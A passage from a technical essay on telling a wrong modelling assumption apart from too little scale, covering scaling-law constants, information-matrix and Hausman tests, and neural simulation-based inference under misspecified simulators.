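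Feedback leaves a similar gap. A bank could add its own interest rates to the inputs and, if it had varied them enough in the past, learn how they affect default. But its data still wouldn't cover a policy unlike any it had tried. For the user who might become a conspiracy theorist, a record of every past conversation would improve the predictions, but somebody would still have to decide whether the system should serve the person who started using it or the person it could turn them into.

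## How to tell a wrong assumption from too little scale

When a model's loss is too high, its developers can enlarge the network or look for a wrong assumption. Evidence can often show which would help in a particular case.

### Where a scaling curve flattens

Developers often describe a language model's loss on new text with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that they fit to the results of many training runs. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that DeepMind built in 2022. The last two terms shrink towards zero, so $E$ is the loss that remains at unlimited scale. In DeepMind's fit it was 1.69 nats per token, nearly nine tenths of the loss that the formula predicts for Chinchilla itself.

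The usual name for $E$ is the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates it with the entropy of the output given the input, which is noise that no predictor can remove. This is correct if the design can come arbitrarily close to the truth. Otherwise

$$E=\text{noise}+\text{structural gap},$$

and the loss is irreducible only for this design. Since the gap can't be negative, $E$ is an upper bound on the noise.

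Suppose two designs learn from the same data, and there is so much of it that each design's loss depends only on its number of parameters. With $N$ million parameters, design A has a loss of $1.5+N^{-1/2}$ and design B has a loss of $1+2N^{-1/4}$.

| Parameters (millions) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 256 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| 4,096 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| 65,536 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

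Design A's loss curve flattens at a constant of 1.5. That curve alone can't show whether the noise is 1.5 with no structural gap, or 1 with a gap of 0.5, and training more models of this design would only measure the 1.5 more precisely. Design B reaches a loss of 1.25 at 4,096 million parameters, so the noise can't be higher than 1.25, and at least 0.25 of design A's constant is structural. Design B's constant could include a gap too, which only a third design could reveal. The models compared also have to be large enough, since design A still has the lower loss at 16 million parameters.

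A loss that some model has reached is a safer upper bound on the irreducible loss than a fitted constant. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte, while the best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the text was new to that model, the irreducible loss is at most about 0.638, whichever formula is fitted. The 0.593 estimate depends on the extrapolation, and such estimates can vary widely with the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of program code, and the Chinchilla law gave a substantial constant while a rival formula gave one close to zero.

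A fitted constant can also be a term that shrinks very slowly. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's internal activations from a few active features, and a large enough one could do so perfectly. Yet *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the scaling formula fitted much worse without a constant. The paper suggests this is because part of the activations has little structure to learn. On random data, the error fell with an exponent of 0.04, so an autoencoder ten times as large would reduce it by only 9%, which is hard to distinguish from a constant error in practice.

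Different fitted constants for two designs are therefore weak evidence on their own. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that read images, and warns that separate constants can absorb differences that exist only within the range of sizes tested. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares standard transformers with models that also contain recurrent layers. Its theory allows a more expressive architecture to have a lower constant. Its experiments gave no clear evidence of this, though more precise estimates could change that conclusion. The result fits the earlier argument that models which write one token at a time restrict the distribution of text very little.

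### Freeing one assumption at a time

A more direct test is to relax one assumption, keep everything else the same, and check whether held-out loss falls. Kato and colleagues recommend a nested sequence of classes, $H_1\subset H_2\subset H_3$, because the best attainable loss can't rise when each class contains the one before. Peterson and colleagues' theories of risky choice form such a sequence.

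If the loss falls, the developers should also try enlarging the network without relaxing the assumption. If the original design catches up as it grows, it only lacked scale, whereas a gap caused by the assumption would remain however large both networks became. The improvement may also be too small to detect without a large test set. Suppose the difference in loss between two models varies across test examples with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Its average over $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, so it takes 10,000 examples to make a gap of 0.01 nats twice its standard error.

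The result is harder to interpret when relaxing an assumption doesn't lower the loss. The more flexible model has more to learn and may need more data, as the flow did with 20 examples. Another wrong assumption may also be preventing the improvement. For example, if every input is a fork in the lane, letting the network choose the spread of a normal distribution doesn't lower the loss, because the best spread is the same for every input. Replacing the normal distribution with a flow lowers the loss by 1.61 nats.

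The data may also contain no information about the assumption. To check this, one can fix the assumption at several values and compare the resulting conclusions and losses. If the conclusions change but the loss doesn't, more scale will not help. For the health agency, assuming a different detection rate changes the inferred infection rate but not the loss.

### Specification tests

White's 1982 paper also offered a test for a wrong model, the information-matrix test. Let $s$ and $h$ be the first and second derivatives of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to a parameter. If the model is correct, then at the true parameter value

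$$E[s^2]+E[h]=0.$$

The test checks whether the sample average of $s^2+h$ is too far from zero to be due to chance. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean and an assumed variance of 1, $s^2$ averages to the true variance and $h$ is −1, so the test checks whether the true variance is 1. If the variance is also a free parameter, the test checks the skewness and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, but the steering angles at the fork have a kurtosis of 1.04, so the test would soon reject the normal model.

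The test has less to detect when the model is very flexible. For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, $E[s^2]$ and $-E[h]$ are equal at the best-fitting value whatever the true probability, so the test can never reject. The same is true of a softmax with unrestricted scores over a few outcomes. Such a model can represent any probabilities over those outcomes, but the interpretation of its scores can still be wrong. For a whole network the test is also impractical. A million parameters give about $5\times10^{11}$ combinations of derivatives to check, and the theory requires a single best set of weights, which large networks don't have.

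The economist Jerry Hausman proposed a different test in 1978. It compares two estimates of the same quantity: $\hat\theta_e$, which is as precise as possible if a doubtful assumption holds, and $\hat\theta_r$, which is less precise but doesn't need the assumption. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta_e)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_r)-\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_e)}.$$

If the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.03, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0025-0.0009}=0.04$. Estimates of 1.2 and 1.0 are then five standard errors apart, and the assumption is almost certainly false. In the drinks market, an estimate of the odds between Coke and 7-Up from all menus would differ sharply from one based only on menus without Pepsi. A similar check for models with a single score is to add up the log-odds around a loop of three responses.

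Hausman's test can't detect an error that affects both estimates equally. Two methods that assume the same wrong detection rate will agree on the same wrong infection rate. With neural networks, the test can also give a false alarm when two networks disagree only because one of them trained badly.

Analysts can also generate artificial data from the fitted model and compare them with real data. At the fork, this would show that the normal model often steers between the lanes, but a comparison of only the mean and variance would show a perfect match. Researchers therefore often train a classifier to distinguish real from simulated data, which can detect differences that nobody thought to look for. High accuracy shows that the model is wrong but not why. If the accuracy stays high as the network inside the model grows, a structural assumption becomes the more likely cause. Accuracy near 50%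 is reassuring only when the real data were not used to train the model, since a model that merely repeated its training examples would pass a comparison with them.

### Networks trained on a simulator

In many sciences, researchers can simulate a process but can't write down the probability of its results. Neural posterior estimation gets around this. Researchers draw many parameter values $\theta$ from a prior distribution, simulate a dataset $x$ for each, and train a network $q$ to predict the distribution of $\theta$ from $x$. The expected loss is

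$$E_{\text{sim}}[-\log q(\theta|x)]=E_{\text{sim}}[-\log p_{\text{sim}}(\theta|x)]+E_{\text{sim}}\big[D(p_{\text{sim}}\,\|\,q)\big].$$

Only the last term depends on the network, and it goes to zero with enough simulations and a large enough network. The network then reports exactly how probable each $\theta$ would be if the simulator were right. Because no real data enter the formula, increasing scale does not correct errors in the simulator. Wei and Jiang (2024), in *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, prove a version of this convergence for economic models. As the number of simulated datasets grows, their network's estimate approaches the average value of $\theta$ given the chosen summary statistics, under the assumed model.

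A second problem with a wrong simulator is that the real data may look unlike anything in the training set. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that standard sampling methods still converge to the best-fitting wrong model in this case. A network may instead output something that doesn't correspond to any coherent Bayesian calculation, according to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this kind of inference.

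Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) ran the first benchmark of the problem in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*. In their simplest example, the simulator draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and the network receives the sample's mean and standard deviation. They added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the data, which raises the sample's standard deviation to about 2.2. In the simulations it is almost always between 0.8 and 1.2. The simulator's exact posterior would still be centred near the sample mean, but it would understate the uncertainty as 0.1 instead of 0.22. The networks did much worse, and two of the three neural methods gave answers that did not overlap at all.

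The same three methods also failed on a model of stock-market volatility and on a standard test problem. Changing the number of layers, the number of units or the type of flow did not qualitatively change the results. Averaging several networks helped in some cases but not all. An older method without a network, which keeps the 1% of simulations most similar to the data, was robust on two of the three tasks. The networks were small by current standards, with 64 units per layer, so these experiments alone don't rule out a benefit from much greater scale. But the training loss constrains a network's output very little for data that the simulator almost never produces.

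### An alarm for wrong simulators

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect real data that differ from the simulations. The network first compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and an extra term in the loss makes these lists follow a standard normal distribution across the simulations. If real data produce lists that don't fit this distribution, the simulator is probably wrong.

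They tested the method on a model of reaction times by replacing 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses or a mixture. The table shows how far the network's answer was from that of a standard sampling method, and how far the compressed data were from the simulations:

| Contamination | Error in the answer | Distance from the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
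| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The alarm tracked the error well here. However, the sampling method used the same wrong model, so these figures measure only how far the network's results were from those the simulator implies.

A misspecification check that uses a network's summary of the data can detect only the errors that show up in that summary. In a task that required inferring two means, two numbers per dataset were enough for the inference, but a network limited to two missed a wrong variance and contaminated data. A network with four numbers detected both, but its estimates were also more distorted.

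Schmitt and colleagues then applied the method to a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. In simulations with a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected three wrong versions of the model 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time from a single time series. With five series, it detected them almost every time. The test did not flag the real German data from March and April 2020, so they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because they had only one real series, and with one series the test would have missed one of their own wrong models 37% of the time.

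### Correcting the simulator

Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, concentrate training on simulations that resemble the observed data. This should reduce errors from extrapolation, but it doesn't make the simulator right. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out that the distance between real and simulated data doesn't by itself show whether the inferred parameters can be meaningfully corrected. Determining that requires additional information about the parameters.

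*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network on between 10 and 1,000 real observations with known parameters, to move simulation-based estimates towards the true values. One of the paper's simulators describes a pendulum without friction. If friction makes the swing shrink in proportion to $e^{-0.2t}$ over ten seconds, the best-fitting constant amplitude is only about 43% of the true starting amplitude, while the frequency hardly changes. In the paper's results, too, friction mainly affects the inferred amplitude. The method outperformed the alternatives, especially when there were few real observations, and its accuracy improved as more were added.

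*MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses text instead, such as the instructions in a psychology experiment. A network predicts from the text how far the real data deviate from the simulations, then subtracts the difference. On a model of decision times, this closed 101% of the gap between an uncorrected network and an ideal one, compared with 80% for RoPE, an earlier method that needs known parameters. RoPE did better on an epidemic model with weekend reporting delays. On real COVID-19 data, the text-based method reduced the predictive loss from 6.93 to 3.16.

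In the benchmarks, though, the researchers created the errors by shifting simulated data, so the network could learn from shifted and unshifted versions of the same data. Real observations don't come with an unshifted version to learn from. For the COVID-19 data, the researchers used a different variant of the method. Its lower loss shows that it predicted those data better, but not that it found better parameters.

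Zaballa and Hui (2026), in *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification*, improved a simulator-trained network's predictions by fine-tuning it on 940 measurements of a signalling system in four cell lines. But fine-tuning can also change a network where the simulator needs no correction, so they suggest comparing how much it changes the network with how much it improves predictions. A large change with little improvement is probably unnecessary. When the true parameters are unknown, they anchor the correction to a best fit from the simulator, so a bias in that fit could remain after the correction.

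### Evidence from outside the data

Some errors leave no trace in the observed data. Ruhlmann and colleagues give the example of a simulator that adds a fixed offset $\lambda$ to every measurement, although the real instrument doesn't:

$$y\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\sigma^2)\ \text{in reality},\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(\theta+\lambda,\sigma^2)\ \text{in the simulator}.$$

If the true $\theta$ is 20 and $\lambda=2$, the simulator reproduces the real data perfectly with $\theta=18$, and more data only make the analyst more confident in 18. The held-out loss is as low as possible, the information-matrix test detects no problem, and no classifier can distinguish real from simulated data. The model isn't misspecified by the usual definition, because one of its parameter values gives the true distribution. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when different pairs of planner and reward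 explain the same behavior equally well.

A few measurements of objects whose $\theta$ is already known would solve the problem. If $\sigma=1$, 25 of them give the offset with a standard error of 0.2. A million measurements of objects whose $\theta$ is unknown would still leave the estimate wrong by 2.

Questions about cause and effect may require an intervention. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are jointly normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A model in which $x$ influences $y$ and a model in which $y$ influences $x$ can both reproduce this distribution exactly, so they have the same loss on any amount of data. But if someone raises $x$ from 0 to 2, $y$ rises by 1 on average in the first model and doesn't change in the second. A randomized experiment with 50 people at each value of $x$ would almost certainly show which model is right.

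New evidence is most useful when it covers the conditions in which people will use the model. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how developers correct robot simulators with recordings of real motion, and warns that a correction fitted to one set of motions may absorb an error from elsewhere in the system. Suppose a simulator overstates both the mass of a robot arm and the force of its motor by 10%. The two errors cancel when the arm is empty, so the simulator predicts every movement correctly and more recordings of the empty arm would not reveal the problem. When the arm pushes a load as heavy as itself across a smooth table, the predicted acceleration is about 5% too high, so a single test with that load would reveal the error.
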